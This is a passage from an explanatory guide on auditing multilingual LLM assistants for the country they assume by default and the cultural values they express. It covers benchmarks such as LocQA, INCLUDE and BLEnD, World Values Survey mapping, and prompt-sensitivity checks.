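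The last two tests alone don't show that translation does no harm, because the two kinds of data also differ in who wrote the originals and on what subjects. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues translated the Chinese examples into English and back, which kept the Chinese subjects but put the text through translation twice. On a Chinese exam, models trained on this data beat models trained on data translated from English in all ten comparisons. The same procedure in Russian, with only 423 examples, gave a lead in six of ten. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that missing local knowledge matters more than translation errors.

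That could explain the result on the Chinese exam, but not all of the results. Locally written data had a large lead on XQuAD, even though knowing about Spain or China should hardly help there. XQuAD provides the passage that contains the answer, and over half of its articles concern North America or Europe. In the open-ended test, the lead was largest on questions translated from English and disappeared on questions that people had originally written in the three languages. Part of the advantage must come from something else about the Aya examples, such as their style or mix of tasks.

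The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, also matters. When Chen and colleagues cut it to a hundredth of its earlier value, the same Qwen model scored 71.9 on the Chinese exam after training on either translation, close to the 72.3 from local data. About 4,000 examples could hardly have taught the model much of what a broad exam covers. The translated data may instead have disrupted knowledge the base model already had, with the lower learning rate reducing the damage.

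Faisal and colleagues report a related result for question answering in Telugu, a language of southern India. A model trained on Telugu questions did about equally well on questions about Asia and Europe. A model trained on English SQuAD and machine translations of it did almost 20 percentage points worse on the Asian questions than on the European ones. The pattern varied by language, though, and in Indonesian the model trained on local questions performed less evenly across regions than the other model. The evidence from CIDAR is thinner. Asked to name a perfume, a model tuned on the localised data chose a name with a regional connection, while one tuned on the plain translation tended towards English names. This is one example, and Alyafeai and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

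These experiments support translating examples that don't depend on place, such as arithmetic, code and most science. All the languages that Chen and colleagues tested have good translation software and plenty of text for training base models, so a developer working in Yoruba would need to check the translations much more closely. The example about John's drive to his sister's house can be translated if an editor also changes the names, units and sums. A question about a tenant's rights in Mexico City needs an author who knows Mexican law, because a translated example about a landlord in Albany would give the wrong answer.

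## How to test which country an assistant assumes

An auditor has to question the finished assistant to learn which country it assumes when a user names none, because reading the dataset can't show this. The auditor also has to separate what the assistant can retrieve (its capability) from what it assumes (its propensity).

For *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They also gave seven models pairs of options, such as an American first name and a Turkish one, and compared accuracy with and without a statement of where the user lived. Stating the country raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for a small Gemma 2 model and by 22 for a larger one.

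These gaps mix two causes, because the version of each question that named a country was in English and the version that didn't was in the local language. A model that reads Bengali badly would show a large gap even if it didn't default to the United States, and the largest gap, 68 points, was in Bengali. To measure the default separately, an auditor should keep the language the same and change only whether the question names the country.

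### The questions in LocQA

LocQA, built by Mor-Lan and colleagues mainly at Google Research, measures what models assume when a question doesn't name a country. Its 44 questions cover facts such as the emergency number, the retirement age, the national currency and the shape of a stop sign. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales, giving 2,156 answers. Each locale pairs a language with a country, so the United States appears under both English and Spanish. The seven English locales don't include Nigeria or India, so an auditor concerned with either would have to add the answers.

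The translators had to avoid words that revealed the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", which means the Israeli one. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions, without adding instructions or examples. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each reply and listed which of the known answers the reply presented as correct.

### The US-bias score

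Counting American answers is not enough, because an American answer is sometimes also the local one. LocQA gives Indonesia's drinking age as 21, the same as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian hasn't revealed which country it assumed. The score therefore subtracts the matches that would occur anyway:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

The observed frequency, $P_{\text{obs}}$, is the share of questions for which the reply includes the US answer. The expected frequency, $P_{\text{exp}}$, is what this share would be if the model picked one of the language's countries at random for each question and gave only that country's answer.

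For example, a test might ask three questions in a language spoken in four countries. For the first question, the US answer is correct in none of these countries, for the second in one, and for the third in all four. The expected frequency of the US answer is $(0 + 0.25 + 1)/3 \approx 0.42$. If the model includes the US answer in two of its three replies, the observed frequency is 0.67 and the score is the difference, 0.25.

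Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated the score separately for the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. Across all models, the US answer appeared in 50 per cent of replies, compared with an expected 26 per cent, so the average score was 0.24. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a model from Abu Dhabi, to 0.42 for Grok 4, from the American company xAI.

The average combines very different kinds of reply, which Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted into five categories:

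| Category | Example | Share of replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Asked in Korean for "my" phone code, the model lists those of Korea, the US and Japan | 17.5 |
| Selection | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gives 911, which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain | 8.7 |
| Erasure | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the US one | 6.5 |
| Framing | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it compares Spanish with English | 1.4 |
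| Valid overlap | Asked in Indonesian for the drinking age, it gives 21 | About 16 (the remainder) |

Erasure is plainly a fault, and it occurred in about one reply in 15. Intrusion is less clearly a fault, because the code does depend on where the user is, as the Korean reply correctly states at the start, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would need the American one. If intrusions were not counted, the observed frequency would fall to 32.5 per cent and the average score to roughly 0.07. Most of the measured bias is therefore American answers added to correct local ones.

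In Spanish, the score penalises even a complete answer, because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales. A model that listed every country's emergency number would always include the American one and would score far above zero.

LocQA also can't show whether the lists favour the United States over other foreign countries, because the judge looked for local answers and the US answer, but not for German or Japanese ones. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*. They asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", in 24 languages and told the models to choose the place themselves. Depending on the model, between 43 and 78 per cent of the choices were countries where the language of the question is official. Among the other choices, Japan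 and the United States were the most common, followed at some distance by India, China and France. The models chose the US more often than Japan for questions on geography and the economy.

That fits LocQA's results by subject. US bias was 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, such as the currency, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture. It was even lower for law, at 0.05, but this doesn't show that models handle foreign law well, because the law category has just three questions and the American answer was already the expected one 54 per cent of the time.

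### How far to trust the scores

With 44 questions, a frequency near 50 per cent in one language has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Averaging over 11 languages reduces this error less than one might expect, because the questions are the same in each language. A gap of 0.05 between two models is too small to decide which one a developer should use. Comparisons between two versions of one model are somewhat more reliable, since both versions are asked the same questions.

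Using a model as judge is a smaller worry. Human checks matched 92 per cent of 80 sampled judgements, and repeating the evaluation with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave almost the same US-bias scores (a correlation of 0.99). The two models could make the same errors, but only large ones could overturn the main result.

Missing answers matter more. The judge found no usable answer in 18 per cent of replies overall, and in 5 to 51 per cent depending on the model. Each such reply lowers the observed frequency but not the expected frequency, so a model that never answered would score about −0.26. Models that answered more often scored higher, with a correlation of 0.80. When Mor-Lan and colleagues counted only replies with an answer, the ranking of models changed somewhat but was broadly similar.

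### Imbalance among countries that share a language

LocQA's regional score shows which countries a model favours within one language. For country $c$ it is

$$B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

where $P_{\text{obs}}(c)$ is the country's share of all the matches between the model's replies and the local answers, and $P_{\text{exp}}(c)$ is its share if the model picked countries at random. Suppose that Brazil and Portugal had different answers to all of 40 questions, and that a model gave the Brazilian answer 30 times and the Portuguese answer 10 times. Brazil's share is 0.75 against an expected 0.5, so its score is 1.5, and Portugal's is 0.5. The average distance from 1, here 0.5, is the model's regional bias for Portuguese.

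In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in English they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. A country with ten times as many speakers scored about 0.19 higher on average, and population explained 41 per cent of the variation.

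Whether this is a fault depends partly on the baseline. A baseline of random choice gives Uruguay the same weight as Mexico, although a question in Spanish is far more likely to come from a Mexican. Relative to the number of speakers, the models may well give small countries more than their share. Even so, the Mexican answer can mislead a Uruguayan who isn't told that the answer varies by country.

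### Base models and their tuned versions

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open models with their base versions to see what post-training contributes. The models came from American, Chinese and Emirati developers and had between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Because base models may not answer a bare question, the researchers first gave both versions three solved examples unrelated to place, such as the sum of 2 and 2.

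US bias was higher after tuning in every model family. It was also higher in larger models than in smaller ones, both before and after tuning. The imbalance among countries sharing a language usually fell instead.

Both changes could occur because tuned models give more answers per question. Suppose a base model, asked in Portuguese for the national currency, answers "the real". Its tuned version answers that the currency is the real in Brazil, the euro in Portugal and the dollar in the United States. Regional imbalance falls because the reply now includes Portugal, but US bias rises because it also includes the United States. Tuned models gave more answers per question, and the models with the largest increase also had the largest rise in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). The correlation with the fall in regional imbalance was weaker, at 0.47, and with so few models it could be due to chance.

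The experiment is therefore good evidence that post-training makes models list more countries and include the United States among them, but much weaker evidence that it makes a model assume its user is American. A fairer test would require a single answer from each version. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did make models choose a place, and found that in English the choices were more concentrated after supervised fine-tuning. Neither result shows which training examples were responsible.

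Mor-Lan and colleagues also argue that the American default persists as models improve, based on a version of the test that names the country. Among models with over 70 per cent accuracy, the more accurate ones gave the US answer in a larger share of their errors. But that share can rise even as mistaken US answers become rarer. If one model makes 30 errors, three of them American, and a better model makes five, one of them American, the share rises from 10 to 20 per cent even though the better model gives the American answer by mistake less often.

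### Do Chinese, French and Emirati models differ?

Nearly all the models in LocQA had a clear US bias, including Chinese models (Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) and French ones (Mistral), so being based outside the United States evidently does not prevent it. Falcon 3 looks like an exception, but one model is little evidence about Emirati developers. Its low score could also reflect its modest size or a large number of replies without a usable answer, and both are worth checking before attributing the score to its origin.

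Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, compared models from different countries more directly. They gave four American and three Chinese models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. They ran each prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, and with an instruction to give a single answer. One annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded which country's rules each reply mainly described. A second annotator checked 150 of them, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.78. The table averages the results over the three instruction conditions.

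| Models and prompt language | US rules (%) | Chinese rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American models, English prompts | 42.9 | 0.4 |
| Chinese models, English prompts | 38.7 | 3.4 |
| American models, Chinese prompts | 0.7 | 48.8 |
| Chinese models, Chinese prompts | 2.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the other replies were general or covered several countries. The language of the prompt made a difference of around 40 points or more, and the developer's country about four at most. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese models chose US rules more often than the American models did (81 per cent against 70).

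Individual models from the same country varied far more. In English, GPT-5.4 described US rules in 25 per cent of replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B in 49 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 54 per cent. In Chinese, Qwen3 8B described Chinese rules in 38 per cent, DeepSeek in 48 per cent and Qwen3.5 9B in 68 per cent. An auditor could predict very little about a model's default from its country alone.

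US rules hardly ever appeared in the Chinese replies, which seems to conflict with LocQA. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies count replies. LocQA counts any reply that includes the US answer, whereas Wang and Suresh put replies that compare several countries in a separate category. Chinese is also easier to match to a country because most of its speakers live in one, so the result may not extend to Spanish or French. Even in Chinese, a speaker who has moved from China to Toronto would often get China's rules instead of Canada's.

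These tests use questions chosen because the answer depends on the country, so they don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 3,000 real English queries and had a model judge whether each reply assumed an American setting without any cue. Without web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in about 9 per cent of replies. Web search significantly reduced this rate only for the Gemini model. The answers to many of the queries, such as a request for foods high in protein, barely depend on the country, so the rate must be higher among queries whose answers do.

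### Tests of local knowledge

Developers more often report tests of knowledge, and readers can easily mistake a good score for evidence of a good default. Three such tests are common. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) adapts MMLU, a set of English exam questions that relies heavily on American knowledge. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses questions from local exams instead of translated ones. *BLEnD* (2024) covers everyday matters, such as food and family life, that encyclopaedias often leave out.

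| Test | Coverage | How it treats place | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | 42 languages | Annotators label which questions need cultural knowledge | The model can use, in other languages, knowledge that an English-language exam expects |
| INCLUDE | 44 languages, 52 countries | Questions come from local exams | The model knows what local examiners ask |
| BLEnD | 13 languages, 16 countries and regions | Questions concern a stated country or region | The model knows common local habits |
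| LocQA | 12 languages, 49 locales | Questions leave the country out | No single meaning; the scores describe which countries' answers appear |

Global-MMLU's culture labels help an auditor separate questions that should have the same answer everywhere from those that assume a particular society.

The best recent figures come from Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, which extends INCLUDE to 91 languages and 86 countries. All questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-5.5 sorted them by type, and human annotators chose the same type for 76 per cent of a sample. These are the scores when the questions were in their original languages:

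| Model | Same answer everywhere (%) | Answer varies by country (%) | Widely documented local fact (%) | Fact found mainly in local sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64.0 | 54.3 | 66.9 | 43.0 |

The last two columns differ because of missing knowledge. All five models answer questions about a country's famous events much more accurately than questions about its folk instruments or local historical figures. The column for answers that vary by country is harder to interpret, because a wrong answer about a speed limit may mean that the model hasn't learned the local limit or that it applied another country's. Romanou and colleagues therefore left questions of this kind out of their analysis of missing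 knowledge.

They also translated every question into English. On facts about particular places, the four leading commercial models they tested scored 4 to 10 points higher in the original language, while 18 of 20 open models did better in English. A developer who tests local knowledge only in English could therefore underrate one assistant and overrate another.

BLEnD's multiple-choice version is becoming too easy for the best systems. Its questions are in English, and the four options reflect different countries (*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, 2026). In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a research competition based on BLEnD, GPT-4.1 scored 97 per cent on the United Kingdom and 95 per cent on the United States, but 80 per cent on Azerbaijan and 77 per cent on Ethiopia. The leading entry scored 96.5 per cent on Ethiopia. The competition also had a version with short written answers in the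 local language, which is closer to how people use an assistant.

### Running the test in an audit

An auditor can measure knowledge and default together by asking each question twice in the same language, once with the country and once without. The questions should be ones for which the local and American answers differ, which removes the need to correct for overlap. It also helps to record single answers and lists separately. The figures below are invented, for an assistant that a developer offers to users in Mexico:

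| Reply to a question in Spanish | Mexico named (%) | No country named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican answer only | 90 | 45 |
| US answer only | 2 | 20 |
| Several countries' answers, or a request for the location | 0 | 30 |
| Another answer or none | 8 | 5 |

The assistant can give the correct Mexican answer to 90 per cent of the questions, so adding more facts about Mexico to its instruction-tuning dataset could correct at most the remaining 10 per cent. The larger problem is that 20 per cent of replies give only the US answer when the question names no country. Adding examples of how to handle such questions is more likely to help.

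The 30 per cent of responses that give a list or ask for the location are faults in some products but not in others. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the location or state which country an answer applies to, which is sensible for a chatbot with users across Latin America. An assistant on a Mexican government website should apply Mexico's rules without asking, and its developer can name Mexico in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. The auditor should then repeat the test with that prompt, because users will never use the assistant without it.

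## How to test which values an assistant expresses

A test of values compares an assistant's answers with people's, because nobody can mark an answer about whether abortion is justifiable as correct or incorrect. Most researchers take both the questions and the people's answers from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed national samples since 1981 and covers 120 countries and territories.

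### From survey answers to a position on a map

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used the method that many later studies copy. They told five of OpenAI's GPT models to answer ten survey questions as "an average human being", without naming a country. One question asked how happy the respondent was, to be answered only with a number from 1 to 4. For all but the oldest model, they repeated the questions with ten versions of the instruction, using phrases such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

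The ten questions are the ones behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which gives each country a position on two axes.

| Axis | Low end | High end | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Survival: economic and physical security | Self-expression: tolerance, participation, quality of life | Happiness, trust in people, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, priorities for the country |
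| Vertical | Traditional: religion, authority, family norms | Secular-rational: less weight on all three | Importance of God, national pride, respect for authority, whether abortion is justifiable, qualities children should learn |

A respondent's horizontal position is

$$x = 1.81\sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j\,\frac{a_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} + 0.38$$

where $a_j$ is the answer to question $j$, $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of people's answers to it, and $w_j$ is its weight. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weights that capture as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The vertical position has its own weights and constants. A country's position is the average for its respondents, and a model's answers go through the same formula.

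The map's two axes capture 39 per cent of the variation in individual answers but about 71 per cent of the variation between societies, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), so the map describes countries better than individuals. A model placed next to Finland may still disagree with most Finns on a particular question. Some questions also don't suit an assistant. For example, it can only guess how someone else would answer a question about signing petitions, because it has never signed one.

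### Early results and current models

The first tests found that models' answers leaned Western. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarises two of these tests, both from 2023. Atari and colleagues found that models' answers to psychological measures most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Durmus and colleagues found that a model still represented some groups' opinions better than others' when the prompt named a country.

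All five models that Tao and colleagues tested leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, 0.20 units away on the map, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The researchers then told the models that the respondent was born and lived in a particular country. This cut GPT-4o's average distance from the named country from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

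Naming a country in a question about values tests whether the model can describe or imitate that country's population, rather than which values it expresses by default. Naming the country in a question about local facts also tests the model's capability rather than its default.

That capability seems to have improved. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) on 40 countries. They asked what share of a population would choose each option, rather than requesting one answer. Naming the country reduced the average distance by 61 to 71 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o in the older study. The newer models and the different way of asking probably both contributed.

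A smaller lean remained even with the country named. The Claude, GPT and Qwen models placed countries too far towards self-expression, but Gemini did not. The three American models also placed countries slightly too far towards the traditional end, while Qwen placed them too far towards the secular end. This difference could reflect national origin, but with only one Chinese model, it could equally be a peculiarity of Qwen.

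### Twelve models on one map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the older method in 2026 with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese project. All the prompts were in English. These are the positions of nine of the models when the instruction had a neutral tone:

| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
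| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | Not placed | Not placed |
| Mistral 7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| AceGPT 7B | Saudi Arabia and China | Not placed | Not placed |

All ten models that could be placed were in the self-expressive half of the map, wherever their developers were based. The developer's country poorly predicts a model's exact position. GPT-4o is 0.5 units from the Chinese model Yi but 3.1 units from GPT-4o-mini, which has the same developer.

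Part of the models' lean towards self-expression may come from comparing a model's single answer with a country's average. Suppose most people in a tolerant country rate the justifiability of homosexuality as 10 out of 10 and the rest give lower numbers, so the average is 8. A model that gives the most common answer scores 10, which puts it further towards self-expression than the country it resembles. Four of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, consistently answered 10.

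The formula for placing a model on the map requires answers to all ten questions, so a model that always refuses even one has no position. AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text, always refused the question about national pride and refused others at some tones. Llama 3.1 always refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion.

Nguyen and Ahmad treat AceGPT as a challenge to the idea that Arabic training data would move a model towards Arab values. When they substituted a neutral value for its missing answer, as an illustration, the model was closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. But they don't endorse this placement, and a model tuned on Arabic might answer differently in Arabic, so AceGPT is better evidence about the limits of the questionnaire than about the effect of Arabic data.

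The study's main subject is how much of a model's position is noise. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt is repeated, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instruction, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent. Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units, which is the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

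The ratio gives good reason not to rank the models, but it is too strict a test for comparing them with countries, because its denominator measures only how much the models differ from one another. Suppose the models' average answers about the importance of God have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one model's answers vary by 0.6 points between repeats and 0.6 between wordings. The ratio is 1.2, so the model fails. But the average answer is 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States, and an auditor could easily tell which the model was closer to. The general lean towards self-expression is therefore much better established than any one model's coordinates.

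### Do models fit their own country best?

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested this directly in September 2026. They gave three models 63 profiles, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Each model answered 100 times for each profile on how important God was in that person's life, from 1 to 10. The researchers then compared the spread of answers with that of real respondents who fitted the profile, using the normalised Wasserstein distance:

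$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\right|$$

Here $F(k)$ is the share of answers at or below $k$. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and 1 if everyone surveyed answers 1 and the model always answers 10. The latest survey wave has no Polish data, so the comparison uses Slovakia's instead.

| Model | American profiles | Slovak profiles | Chinese profiles |
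|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.199 |
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.288 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.348 | 0.286 | 0.436 |

No model matched its own country best, and Qwen matched the Chinese worst of all. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for Chinese people, but 52 per cent of the Chinese respondents had answered 1.

A model could match the low distances of Bielik and Gemma on Chinese profiles while knowing little about China. The Chinese average is 2.8, so a model that answered 1 for every Chinese person would have a distance of about $(2.8-1)/9 = 0.20$, which is no worse than Gemma's and only slightly worse than Bielik's. Czolgowski and Iyasele also contradict themselves about Gemma. They report that it answers 7 for nearly every profile, but that would put it at least $(7-2.8)/9 \approx 0.47$ from a population with the Chinese average. Either this description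 or Gemma's reported distance of 0.199 must be wrong, so Gemma's row is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The result for Qwen doesn't have this problem, but it comes from one question and one small model. Other Qwen models err in the opposite direction. Qwen3.6-Plus made countries too secular in tests by Daryani and colleagues, and Qwen2.5 3B was the most secular model that Nguyen and Ahmad placed. So exaggerated religiosity isn't a general trait of Alibaba's models, let alone of Chinese models. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that raters during post-training preferred politely religious answers to blunt secular ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, and comparing Qwen with its base model would be a first step toward testing it. The study does show that a model can fail to imitate Chinese people even when its developer is based in China.

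### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using simple prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They chose this method over a questionnaire because answers to direct questions about values depend heavily on wording, and few users ask such questions. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the same model and asked it to rate the writer's opinion of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They tested each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supports.

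Western models gave relatively favourable answers about people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Russian models gave relatively favourable answers about people who were positive about Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models gave particularly negative answers about critics of China. The largest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models' answers were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models' answers were much more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

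That comparison changes the language as well as the developer, and language alone can affect the answers. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models answer more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Buyl and colleagues also averaged each region's models across languages and still found regional differences, but some of the language effect may remain because the models don't all support the same languages. The Arab result also comes from only two models, one from the United Arab Emirates and one from Saudi Arabia.

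Having each model rate its own descriptions adds another uncertainty. A Chinese and an American model could write the same neutral paragraph about a dissident but rate it differently for negativity. An auditor who repeats the experiment should have one judge, preferably a person, rate all the descriptions without knowing which model wrote them.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok towards people with progressive views. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was closer to domestic Chinese positions than Alibaba's, which was more international. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they made their models. In an interview with Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, acknowledges that the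 effects may be fairly small in isolation.

These findings are compatible with Qwen's poor fit to Chinese respondents because the tasks differ. Czolgowski and Iyasele told the models whom to imitate and compared the answers with public opinion. Buyl and colleagues gave no such instruction and compared the models with one another. A model can describe a Hong Kong activist less favourably than American models do and still be inaccurate when it imitates a retired man in Chengdu answering a question about how religious he is.

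Developers are also likely to care about some subjects more than others. A company in Beijing has obvious reasons to control what its assistant writes about Chinese leaders, and far fewer to check its estimate of how many people think God is important. If the company does adjust the political answers, they will probably follow official positions more closely than public opinion, and comparing them with a survey of the public would not reveal that.

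Regional differences are also consistent with all ten models being in the same half of the cultural map. Positions of 1.3 and 3.7 are both in the self-expressive half, and the map includes no question about Hong Kong. An auditor should therefore describe the result in terms of the task. Buyl and colleagues' evidence can support the claim that a model is more favourable to Chinese leaders than American models are, but not the claim that it has Chinese values.

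### Wording, option order and forced choice

Small changes in how a survey question is presented can affect people's answers. With models, such changes can shift the answers by more than the cultural differences the test is meant to find. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the countries' answers.

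The researchers also tested values indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to rate them. Requiring a reason before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling the models that they were a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers adviser. This second result is weaker evidence of instability, because an employer and an applicant may reasonably want different letters.

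Forcing a model to choose can produce a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to decline. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy among 11 countries when they offered four options, each favouring one side or the other. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

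This shows that the hierarchy depended on the format, but it doesn't prove that the model is impartial. Developers train assistants to avoid ranking people by nationality, and a model could give the approved answer here and still treat nationalities differently when sorting job applications. Any experiment that makes a model take sides between countries needs the same check.

Asking a model to estimate the spread of opinion in a population seems to give steadier results. Daryani and colleagues cite a study in which these estimates correlated above 0.96 when the prompt was reworded. A correlation can remain high even if every answer shifts in the same direction, so an auditor should also check how much the answers changed. This format also measures the model's estimates of a population's opinions, which may have little to do with the views it expresses when a user asks for advice.

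### What a sound test reports

Because so many choices affect the result, Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means publishing the prompts and analysis method before collecting any answers. The auditor should then vary the wording, tone and order of options, and report the range of results as well as the average. If a forced choice is necessary, the auditor should also include a version with a neutral option.

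The questions should keep the survey's own wording. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" so that AceGPT wouldn't refuse to answer, and this was the noisiest question in their test. When they restored the original wording, which asks how important God is, the question's median noise ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95. The auditor's users may not speak English, so the questions may need translating, and translations should come from the survey's official questionnaires where these exist.

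A test should count refusals separately for each question. Replacing a refusal with a middle value invents an opinion, and dropping the question without comment hides that the model avoids it. Nguyen and Ahmad also recommend drawing no cultural conclusions from questions with a noise ratio above 1. That is reasonable, but the results for those questions should still be reported, because it matters to users if an assistant's view of abortion depends on whether they sound friendly.

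Results for separate questions and countries are more useful than one overall score. Khan and colleagues found that when they grouped countries by one or two cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six barely better than chance, so a good match on religion is little evidence of a match on family or work. An average across countries can also hide opposite changes. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik on five American profiles, using survey questions unrelated to religion, and its distance from those profiles on the question about God fell by 17 per cent. For the other 58 profiles, the average change was not statistically significant, but the distance from Chinese profiles rose by 50 per cent and the distance from Slovak ones fell by 10 per cent.

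The report should also give the year of the survey. On average, the models that Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries closest to their positions between 4.5 and 7 years before the latest survey. Only four of the 40 countries had changed little over the period studied, so comparing a model with an old survey can make it look more accurate than it is.

Finally, an auditor should include a task that resembles what users do. The assistant could describe public figures, as in Buyl and colleagues' experiment, or respond to everyday situations built from the survey questions, as in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026). Tao and colleagues warn that people's survey answers are somewhat related to their behavior, but we can't assume the same of a model.

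### Why a national average is a poor target

A model that always answers 7 when asked how important God is nearly matches the American average of 6.7, but it represents neither the devout nor the atheists. Thirty-nine per cent of Americans answer 10, and a second, smaller cluster answers 1.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that half a country answers 1 and the other half answers 10, while a model answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half. Both averages are 5.5, so comparing them shows no error, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.44, slightly worse than Qwen's score for the Chinese. Bielik came close to this extreme with American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. It answered 5 in 90 per cent of its replies, although 37 per cent of the men had answered 10.

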